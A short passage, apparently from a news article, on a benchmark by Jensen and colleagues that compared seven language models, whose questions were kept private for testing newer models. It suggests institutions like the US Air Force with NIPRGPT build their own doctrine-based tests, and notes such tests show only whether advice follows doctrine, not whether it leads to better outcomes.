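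Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the rankings are out of date. The method is still useful, and Jensen and colleagues kept most of the questions private so that they could test newer models on questions that weren't in their training data. They recommend that each institution build its own version before relying on a model. The US Air Force, for example, has let its personnel experiment with language models on a system called NIPRGPT, and could test those models against its own doctrine. Such a test would show whether a model's advice follows the doctrine, but not whether following it would lead to a better outcome.
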